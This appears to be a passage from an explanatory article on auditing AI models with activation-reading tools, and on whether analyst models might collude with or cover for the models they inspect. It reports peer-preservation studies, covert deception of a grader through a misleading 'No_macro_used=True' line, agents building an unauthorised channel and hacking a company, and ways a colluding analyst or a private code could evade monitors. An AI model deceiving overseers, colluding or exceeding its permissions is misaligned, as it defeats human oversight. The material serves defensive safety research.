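The researchers don't know why the models behave like this. They list role-play, imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real preference for preservation as possible explanations. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI.

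So the behaviour doesn't seem to be specifically loyalty to other AI systems. But a general reluctance to get anyone shut down or fired could still make an analyst mislead people. That reluctance would apply to any target, so switching to a different analyst model might not remove it.

The same replication mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built a message board without permission to communicate with one another, and took unauthorised actions to help their peers. This is some evidence that agents can coordinate outside a test, although they weren't analysing one another.

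Models can also be too lenient towards their own work. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same material more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when it appeared in a user's message. In a test with code patches, a model had a 99% chance of rating a working patch above a broken one when the patch came from the user, 92% when it was in the model's previous turn, and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. In another test, a model was five times more likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

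These results are fairly reassuring about using a copy of a model as its analyst. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just written, and just telling the model that it was the author had little effect. An analyst normally receives the target's activations or transcripts in a new conversation, where the models judged best. The bias is more likely to affect an agent that writes a report and then checks it in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues think this leniency probably has different causes from collusion between scheming models, though the consequences can be similar.

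OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. A colluding analyst would be doing the same. In controlled tests built with the safety lab Apollo Research, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. After training against scheming, the rates were 0.4% and 0.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement may be partly due to the models getting better at recognising tests.

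The case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published report on the model's abilities and risks) comes from the model's actual training. The model was told to complete a task without macros (stored shortcuts for a series of commands). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA explanations as evidence that the model meant the line to mislead whatever was grading it. This deception benefited the model itself rather than another model.

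An analyst might also mislead because it expects its findings to affect training. If an auditor reports a hidden goal, the developer may train it away, so a model trying to preserve the goal would have a reason to leave it out of the report. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes reasoning of this general kind. The two Apollo researchers noticed in transcripts from standard tests that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considered how its actions would shape future models. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later.

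The test situations were artificial, but they didn't mention training or future models, and nobody was trying to elicit the reasoning. It appeared in only one or two of every thousand runs, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!* (2026). GLM-5.3 also seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. Their examples show that a model can think about the effects of training unprompted, but none shows a model using this to protect a bad goal or another model.

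Models may also learn about oversight from what people publish. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces behaviour. Cam proposes that developers remove information about specific tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models, but says the case for this rests mostly on intuition. Descriptions of NLAs and how auditors use them would be an obvious thing to remove, because an analyst that had read them would find it easier to recognise an audit.

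### A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor

A private code can start by accident. If the verbalizer uses "however" more often when it describes poetry, the reconstructor can learn to treat the word as a sign of poetry. The reward then strengthens this pattern. A human reader would see an ordinary "however" and not know that it signals poetry.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by rewriting the explanations, giving the new versions to the reconstructor and measuring how far the FVE fell. Several of the rewrites keep the meaning but should break a code that depends on the wording:

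- Shuffling the snippets removes anything encoded in their order. Five snippets can come in 120 different orders, which is enough to carry almost seven bits of hidden information.
- Paraphrasing removes most of what the choice of words could encode.
- Translating the explanation into French also removes anything that depends on English words or spelling.

These rewrites caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of a code.

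Two other rewrites did lower the FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. One removed contradictions from the explanation, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Both delete information, so we would expect a loss even without a code. Still, the loss from removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor was using claims that couldn't all be true, like the three different wrong names for Jonn Hart.

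The tests would probably miss a code based on meaning. If a remark about gardening stood for the target's hidden goal, a paraphrase or French translation would still be about gardening. The NLA trained on false summaries would probably have passed too, because its false claims were ordinary statements that survive translation. The tests could also miss a code for something rare, because they average over many activations.

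Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough training pressure would probably produce a private code. Both halves of an NLA are full language models, so they could encode and decode almost any convention. The warm start and the KL penalty make such a code less likely, but they don't remove the incentive to develop one. The writing got steadily worse during training, even in the runs that stayed readable.

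Longer training also brings diminishing gains, because the FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds 0.03, the next 0.03 takes another 2,000 steps. A much better score takes far more training, which adds to the pressure that could produce a code. The tests therefore need repeating for every new NLA, particularly one trained for longer than those Anthropic tested.

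### Why a verbalizer may be honest when the target is not

An auditor who asks a model directly whether it suspects a test has to trust the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer may be honest even when the target would lie, because training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation as fully as possible. A claim that hides part of the activation usually gives the reconstructor less information. The verbalizer also sees only one activation, so it has less information for working out who would benefit from a lie.

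The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 supports this argument. The target had learned about the grading flaws from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases. The NLA began as a copy of the target, but its own training did not include these documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. As the NLA's training went on, its explanations generally mentioned the biases more often, and some named the Oxford study.

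If the verbalizer did inherit the target's tendency to conceal, its training seems to have worked against that tendency. But the trend wasn't smooth. Mentions spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers don't know why.

The NLA's explanations for Opus 4.6 also included things that the model had left out. In one test, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA's explanations referred to deception at the token where Opus 4.6 gave the answer. The researchers read this as the model registering the mismatch, since nothing earlier suggested a plan to deceive.

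But none of these targets had a reason to deceive an NLA. Haiku 3.5 had learned to hide its motive from users, but nobody had trained it to hide anything from a tool that reads activations. A target that reasons about training the way GLM-5.3 sometimes does would be more dangerous. A verbalizer copied from it might describe activations honestly during training, to avoid being changed, and mislead only during an audit.

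To cover for the model it studies, the analyst would have to tell an audit from training. The fixed prompt doesn't help, because it is the same in both. The activations might help, since about 95% of the text used to train Anthropic's NLAs was general text and the rest was chat transcripts. An activation from a long conversation about hidden goals could look unusual. An auditor could make it less unusual by including many such conversations in the NLA's training data.

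The argument may make deliberate deception by a verbalizer less likely, but it gives no reason to rule out a private code, because the reward is for encoding, not for truth. It is also weaker for innocent omissions, such as a concept the analyst has learned to treat as background.

### An agent that knows what it is auditing

Most of this argument doesn't apply to an agent. In the Haiku 3.5 audit, the instructions told the agent to find the root cause of the target's misalignment, so it didn't have to infer the purpose of the work. It could also communicate with the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it didn't know the paper that introduced the auditing game. They had to consider what the agent might have learned from published research, which is hardly a concern for a verbalizer reading single activations.

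In a real audit, the agent could also find evidence of a hidden goal and leave it out without being penalized, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In the auditing game, a grader knew the hidden motive and could mark down a report that missed it. Even if the NLA describes the goal accurately and clearly at 50 tokens, the agent decides whether those explanations reach the report if it is the only one reading them.

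It is less clear whether an agent would have a motive to cover for its target. The agent is a general-purpose model doing ordinary agentic work, much like the critics in the peer-preservation scenarios, and has no special training that rewards describing a target fully. But Sonnet 4.6 exposed another Claude model in the successful runs, so agents don't automatically protect models from the same family. A harder test would be to tell some agents that a damaging report will get the target deleted, tell others nothing, and compare how often each group reports the planted motive.

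## What do consistency tests catch?

A consistency test checks an analyst using only the analyst and its outputs. An auditor can ask the same question again, reword it, compare explanations of neighbouring tokens, delete a claim to see whether reconstruction gets worse, or ask the analyst how confident it is. None of these tests requires knowing the right answer, so they are easy to run on a real audit, but they also never compare an answer with the truth.

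### Asking again

An activation oracle picks its words partly at random, so an auditor can repeat a question and see which answer appears most often. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a trial on the Taboo task, where the oracle normally named the secret word 46.6% of the time. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. That left 19.4% of the questions, for which 94.3% of the answers were right.

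With 1,000 questions, the auditor would keep about 194 answers, of which 183 would be right and 11 wrong. The filter would also discard about 280 right answers. Agreement is therefore a good filter in this task, but some wrong answers are stable enough to pass it.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor asks an oracle twenty times what the target is thinking about at one token. The oracle answers eighteen times that the target is checking its arithmetic and twice that the target suspects a test. The target does suspect a test, so the majority answer is wrong despite 90% agreement.

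More repetition won't fix this. If the oracle has a 90% chance of giving the arithmetic answer each time, it will give that answer about 180 times in 200 attempts. The chance that the right answer gets a majority in 20 attempts is less than one in a million. Repetition helps when mistakes are scattered. If an oracle is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will almost always be the most common one. In both cases, asking more often gives a better estimate of how likely the oracle is to give an answer, not how likely that answer is to be true.

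Repeated sampling helps less with NLAs, because most of their explanations contain false claims. Dingeto sampled five explanations of each activation and had a separate judge pick the most truthful. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because the five rarely included a mostly true explanation.

### Turning agreement into a confidence

An auditor would like to know how much to trust a particular answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer. They used four oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and target models each hiding one of 20 secret words. Each answer either gave the right word or didn't, so scoring required no judgment. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples for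 each method and oracle. An oracle that ignored the activations could have been right at most 5% of the time, because the rest of its input was the same for all 20 words.

The five methods were:

1. **Answer probability.** Multiply the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer.
2. **Agreement.** Sample twenty answers and use the share that match the most common one.
3. **Stated number.** Ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
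4. **Scored labels.** Ask for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", but read the probability the oracle gives each label instead of letting it write one.
5. **Forced choice.** Give the oracle the 20 candidate words one at a time as its answer, and compare the probabilities it assigns them.

A confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed

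calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If an oracle is right 41% of the time and always reports 100% confidence, its error is 59 points. If it always reports 41% instead, its error is zero, even though its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore also measured separation, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separation is 50% when confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

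The table gives the range across the four oracles, with agreement at the standard sampling temperature of 1.0.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 8–13 | 92–96% |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 6–18 | 72–89% |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 4–26 | 67–91% |
| Scored labels ("very high") | 22–43% | 7–43 | 64–81% |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 56–78 | 40–53% |

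Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65% across the settings tested. Forced choice was the best method for separating right from wrong answers on every oracle, and the stated number was always the worst. For free-text answers, agreement was the safest choice because its largest calibration error was smaller than the other methods'. Answer probability and scored labels did better than agreement on some oracles but much worse on others.

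The oracles' stated confidence was useless. One oracle wrote "100" for practically every answer, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. In one pair of samples, where the target was hiding the word "blue", the oracle wrote "100" for both a right answer and a wrong one. Agreement gave the right answer 75% and the wrong one 10%. The oracle holds some information about its own uncertainty, since the scored labels recovered part of it, but the number it writes doesn't reflect that information.

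Forced choice did well partly because it excludes generic words, which can outrank the right one in free text. Say an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, "blue" 10%, and the other 19 candidates 5% between them. In free text it will probably write "secret". If only the 20 candidates count, "blue" gets 10/15, or 67%. But the auditor has to supply the list, and if the real secret isn't on it, the oracle will still name one of the listed words, perhaps with high confidence.

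Agreement also depends heavily on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle repeated itself so much that its agreement was off by 61 points as an estimate of its accuracy. At 1.75, the error was 4 points, although the oracle was right about equally often at both temperatures (22% and 20%). The auditor therefore has to choose a temperature at which agreement happens to match accuracy. Five secret words with known answers were enough to find a good temperature.

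A confidence calibrated on one kind of secret may not work for another. Torrielli and colleagues used known answers to correct the Qwen3-8B oracle's answer probabilities. The error was about 2 points when they fitted the correction to a random half of the samples and tested it on the other half, but about 13 points when they fitted it to ten words and tested it on the other ten. Some words are harder for the oracle to read than others. With agreement, it found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%.

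All of these were everyday words, and all four oracles used the same training recipe. A hidden goal differs from a secret word much more than "moon" differs from "rock", so 90% agreement about a goal doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. Even a perfectly calibrated method would get one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and if the oracle has learned to ignore the goal, those errors may fall on the questions about the goal.

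NLAs don't provide confidence estimates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that if their NLA detects suspicion of a test in 20% of transcripts, this doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using such figures only to compare conditions.

### Rewording the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw ten-point shifts after rewording questions to their oracles, but these shifts are hard to interpret. One test compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer that the oracle could agree with, so a change between the two may come from the hint as much as from the wording.

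The number of changed answers can also be larger than the change in score. If rewording corrects 20 answers out of 100 and makes 10 correct ones wrong, the score rises by ten points, but 30 answers have changed.

Researchers who know the right answers can choose a question wording that works. For each of their secret-keeping tasks, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions, picked the one that did better on a separate set of prompts, and reported its results. An auditor looking for an unknown goal can't choose a wording this way, so their results will probably be somewhat worse than the published scores.

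Rewording a question is a good way to expose answers that have little to do with the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that, in the arithmetic test, the oracle kept repeating 10 when asked whether the target was about to produce a number, but 12 or 123456789 when asked whether the target was planning an answer. Repeating either question might well have produced the same number again. The mistake becomes obvious only when an auditor compares the answers to the two questions or changes the sum.

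A bias towards one answer is another kind of stable error. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the question. On a test of whether the target was flattering the user, this kept one oracle's accuracy at 50%, the same as guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of taking the written answer, separation was 83%. An auditor who has only the written answers could also ask the opposite question. If an oracle answers "No" both to "Is the target flattering the user?" and to "Is the target giving its honest view?", at least one of its answers is unreliable.

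Torrielli and colleagues varied the input instead of the question. They added the target's activation to the oracle's own at five strengths, from half to one and a half times the normal strength, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. Separation was between 68% and 76% for three of the oracles and no better than chance for the fourth. Asking the same question twenty times worked better.

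### Comparing neighbouring tokens

An NLA explains each token's activation separately, so one can also look for claims that repeat across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and, for each claim in the final explanation, counted how many of the earlier explanations also made it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Consistency tests might work because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, while a theme that is really in the activation tends to stay. For example, three different wrong names for Jonn Hart each appeared in an explanation about somebody's real name.

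A trend like this can still leave a lot of doubt about any single claim. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are true, and that 60% of the true claims recur but only 30% of the false ones do. The recurring claims would then be 18 true and 21 false. Recurrence would have raised the chance that a claim is true from 30% to 46%, so an auditor who believed every recurring claim would still be wrong more often than right.

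The explanations aren't independent. Neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, and the same NLA explains them all, so a habitual mistake can recur as easily as a true claim. Themes are also easier to repeat than details and more often true, which may partly explain why recurring claims are more often true.

A claim's recurrence is more convincing when comparable claims rarely appear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, along with four similar cases in other languages. In each case, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not have produced that pattern.

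A consistency test can also reject true claims that appear at only a few tokens. Requiring a claim to appear at several tokens could discard the secret words that Bazzani and Mossing found mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. It would also have discarded the NLA's references to deception in the test with the rigged calculation tool, because they appeared at the answer and not at the tokens before it.

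Some of the most frequent claims may be of little use to an auditor. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, certain labels appeared in nearly all of the explanations, but the subject researchers had fine-tuned the model on appeared in only some. The explanations also usually named a secret word and described its concealment at different positions. The paper suggests that one strong concept may crowd out another in a short explanation.

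### Deleting a claim

If a claim in an NLA's explanation contributed real information about the activation, deleting that claim should make the reconstruction worse. This test needs a reconstructor, so it can't be run on an oracle.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. But the results varied so much between transcripts that the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

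Removing or changing one claim can have little effect on reconstruction because explanations repeat themselves. If three snippets mention a rabbit, deleting one of them makes little difference, even if it is true. A single detail is also a small part of the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested copies of explanations with one claim changed. The reconstructor barely preferred the originals to these copies, which kept between 96% and 98% of the original wording.

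The test can even rank a false claim above a true one. One of Dingeto's artificial stories was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described Mia at a market with a mirror. Dingeto replaced each claim with an alternative and measured the drop in a reconstruction score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing "mirror" lowered the score by 0.11 and replacing "market" lowered it by 0.10, but replacing the true name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had learned to get useful information from the false words, so a test based on reconstruction would have kept them and thrown out the true one.

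The edits need checking too. Dingeto first had a language model rewrite the claims, but in almost a third of cases the model changed more than the intended claim. These extra changes made about seven times as many claims appear to matter to the reconstruction.

### Omissions and cover stories

The table sets out whether each test can be expected to catch honest errors, blind spots and collusion.

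| Test | Error | Blind spot | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Guesses that vary, but not stable mistakes | Only if the missing answer turns up in some samples | Only if the analyst slips |
| Rewording | Answers that depend on the question | Sometimes, if one wording draws out the answer | Only if the cover story changes |
| Forced choice | Many vague or generic answers | Yes, if the missing answer is on the list | Possibly |
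| Comparing tokens | Details that vary | No | No |
| Deleting a claim | Weak evidence only | No | No |
| Stated confidence | No | No | No |

Deleting claims can't reveal what the analyst missed. An auditor could instead add a claim, such as "the model suspects a test", and see whether the reconstruction improves. Dingeto's control used roughly this method on topics known to be in the activation and missed most of them. So if the reconstruction doesn't improve, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test.

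Forced choice is more promising. In 44% to 64% of Torrielli and colleagues' samples, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty free-text answers contained the secret word. Forced choice found the word in 23% to 30% of those cases, compared with 5% for guessing, so the oracle had information that was missing from all twenty answers. An auditor could score a list of possible goals in the same way, but would miss any goal not on the list.

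An oracle can have a blind spot even when its confidence is high. Bersia and Gaintseva's "leaf" oracle gave its top answers very high confidence even though it usually missed the word.

A colluding analyst could pass all of these tests by giving the same false explanation each time. It could also choose false claims that barely lower its test score. In an experiment on a version of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one. A random false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173, but the least damaging one lowered it by only 0.022. A search program found that word by trying the possible replacements, so the result shows that such false claims exist but doesn't show that an NLA would find them by itself.

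An auditor who suspects a blind spot or collusion should pay attention to the rare answers, which an agreement filter removes. In the made-up case, the two answers that mentioned a test were the right ones. If an analyst mentions a hidden goal in 5% of its answers, twenty samples have a 64% chance of including at least one mention, and fifty have a 92% chance. But most rare answers will be ordinary wrong guesses, and the auditor can't identify the right ones by asking the analyst again.

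## Does a second, different analyst help?

Asking the same analyst again can't reveal what it always leaves out, so an auditor might add a second analyst built from a different model. Both read the same activations, and the auditor looks more closely wherever their accounts differ. This catches problems that only one analyst misses, but not problems that both miss, because their accounts won't differ there.

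### How often both analysts miss a problem

Suppose each analyst misses a fraction p of all problems. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss problems independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the share that both would miss by chance. The second is the covariance of the misses, the amount by which joint misses exceed chance. For p = 0.2, the formula gives these results for every 100 problems:

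| Correlation r | Both miss | Only one misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

At r = 0.5, the second analyst cuts the undetected problems from 20 to 12, because it has a 60% chance of missing any problem the first one missed. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and there are no false alarms, one clean report lowers that chance to 2.2%. A second clean report lowers it to 0.4% if the analysts are independent, but only to 1.3% if r is 0.5.

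Two NLAs that both invent names and quotations would disagree at almost every token, and the auditor would have to investigate everything. It is more practical to turn each account into an answer to a fixed question, such as whether the target suspects a test, and compare the answers. But then the comparison only covers questions the auditor thought to ask.

### Why analysts miss the same things

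Two analysts that start from the same base weights have the same knowledge and many of the same habits. Different base models can also be alike. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that found hidden dependence between model families and traced it to shared training text, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and similar methods of alignment training.

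Analysts can also learn to read activations from the same examples. If two oracles from different companies train on the same million questions, and none is about a concealed motive, neither has practised reporting one. Two NLAs that start from Claude's summaries learn the same idea of what is worth mentioning. Training on similar target models can have a comparable effect. In the Taboo experiment by Bersia and Gaintseva, even an oracle trained on a model with a different secret word missed more than the oracle trained on the original model.

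Sometimes the two analysts are agents that read the same NLA explanations, not the activations. Suppose the explanations omit 10% of the problems, and each agent independently overlooks 20% of the rest. Together, the agents miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2², or 13.6%, of the problems. Replacing one agent with a better one can't bring this below 10%.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Researchers have measured error correlations between language models many times, though for answering questions and judging answers rather than for reading activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used public results from two leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. One model from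 Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They measured similarity as

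(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so good models don't look similar just because both are usually right. The researchers grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

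Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of a group of small open models, which were much less accurate, had a correlation of 0.20.

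Capability may not fully explain why the models' errors are correlated. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three frontier models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but their errors were still correlated at 0.60.

It is also unclear how much an auditor gains by choosing a model from another company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models with one another, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of family when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Using a different model was still better than asking the same one twice. Two answers from one model had errors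 correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the test, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two models.

The size of the correlation varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### A weaker analyst can be a good second reader

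The lowest correlation that Hossain and colleagues found was 0.07, between frontier models and small open ones. To see whether such a pairing is worthwhile, we need the formula for two analysts with different miss rates:

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

On the main set of questions, the frontier models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small ones about 34%. The formula gives these approximate results:

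| Pair | Correlation | Both wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 5.3% | 11% |
| One frontier model and one small open model | 0.07 | 4.8% | 35% |

The small model is wrong three times as often, but it catches the frontier model's errors at least as well. But using it means somebody has to settle about three times as many disagreements.

The same could hold for activation analysts. An outside model that reads the target somewhat less well than a copy does could still be the better second analyst if it misses different things. The studies above don't establish what r would be for a copy and an outside model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports similar average scores for the two, but analysts with the same average may fail on the same activations or on different ones.

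### Adding more analysts

Panels of models give less evidence than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

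n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of those 51 answers may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people rejected, but an auditor who treated unanimity as near-certainty would still have been far too confident.

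With three or more analysts, even an exact value of r doesn't determine how often all of them miss a problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of problem, and compare two groups of three analysts:

| Kind of problem | Who misses it in group 1 | Who misses it in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
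| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each analyst misses half of the problems and any two analysts both miss the same quarter, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But the analysts in group 1 never all miss the same problem, while those in group 2 all miss a quarter of them.

Chen also tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% in estimates based on pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The rate that matters to auditors is how often every model fails on the same problem, and they can measure it only on problems with known answers.

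### What agreement between explanations can show

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used agreement between models to check explanations of a target's internals. DECODE is a visual tool for reviewing SAE features. The researchers tried it on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every feature, and three metrics scored each explanation:

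- The fuzz score measures whether a model that has the explanation can tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones.
- The detection score measures whether it can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- The embedding score compares the meaning of the explanation with the meaning of those texts, without asking a model to judge.

DECODE splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A feature's consensus score is higher when its groups include phrases from more of the explainers. If each explainer writes one phrase and all three match, the score is 1. If only two match, it is 0.33, and if none match, it is 0.

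A low score could mean that the explainers did badly or that the feature has no clear meaning. To tell which, a person looks at the texts, the phrases and the metrics together and assigns the feature to one of five categories. One category is for good explanations, and two are for explanations that miss a pattern in the wording or in the context. The other two are for faults in the SAE, where a feature activates on unrelated texts or a pair of features splits one concept arbitrarily. After a person has labelled a small number of features, a classifier labels the rest.

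Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on this. All three concluded that most failures came from features that activated on unrelated texts, so improving the explainers would not have fixed most of the problem.

To check the labels, one of DECODE's developers relabelled 233 features with access to Claude Opus 4.8's labels and reasons. The evaluation used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false labels, and counts all five categories equally.

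| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on the scores, no human judgement | 0.36 |
| One expert, with automatic labelling of the rest | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The single experts barely beat the thresholds overall, but they made different mistakes. The thresholds found only 10% of the features that activated on unrelated texts and labeled 58% of those features well explained. The experts found 67% to 87% of the same features.

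Most of the improvement from combining experts came from dividing up the work, so it is weaker support for a second opinion than it appears. Each expert had looked at different features, so combining their labels replaced many poor automatic labels with manual ones. This gained a net 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting gained nine. Voting had little chance to help, because only 33 of the 233 features had manual labels from more than one expert.

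None of the conditions used agreement between the explainers alone, so the study doesn't measure how often an explanation is right when three models agree on it. Llama was both an explainer and the model behind two of the metrics, which makes the checks less independent than they appear.

Consensus among explainers can miss a fault even when every explanation is right. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another activated only on "state". Each explanation fitted its own feature, but an expert had to compare the two features to see that the first made an arbitrary exception for "state". Three explainers could also agree on a label that is too broad, like the one for "stop".

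Consensus can also influence the people checking it. One expert usually read the shared phrases before the texts and later reversed three judgements. The researchers saw no such effect in the work of the other two, who formed their own views first.

### Using a different method

A second language model may share the first one's tendencies, so an auditor could instead use a different kind of tool, such as an SAE or a probe. SAEs and probes apply fairly simple calculations to an activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that this makes them less able to invent things than a verbalizer. But these tools may miss information that an activation encodes in a more complicated way.

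Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether SAE features supported the claims in their NLA explanations. They report strong agreement but say it was hard to measure precisely, because NLA claims are often more specific than the concepts that features capture. For example, an NLA explanation might include the claim that a passage cites a particular Korean chronicle, while the active features are about Korean history. Those features are consistent with the claim, but they would be just as consistent with a passage that cited another chronicle or none.

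The agreement is therefore mainly evidence about themes, which were already the most reliable part of the explanations. A language model usually writes the SAE labels too, so an auditor who wants an independent check should read the texts that activate a feature as well as its label.

In the rigged-calculator test, the NLA's explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem and influenced the answer more than the tool's 492 did. This supports the NLA's account of the arithmetic. It doesn't confirm the explanations' references to deception, because a graph of which number had more influence would look much the same whether or not the model meant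 to hide the discrepancy.

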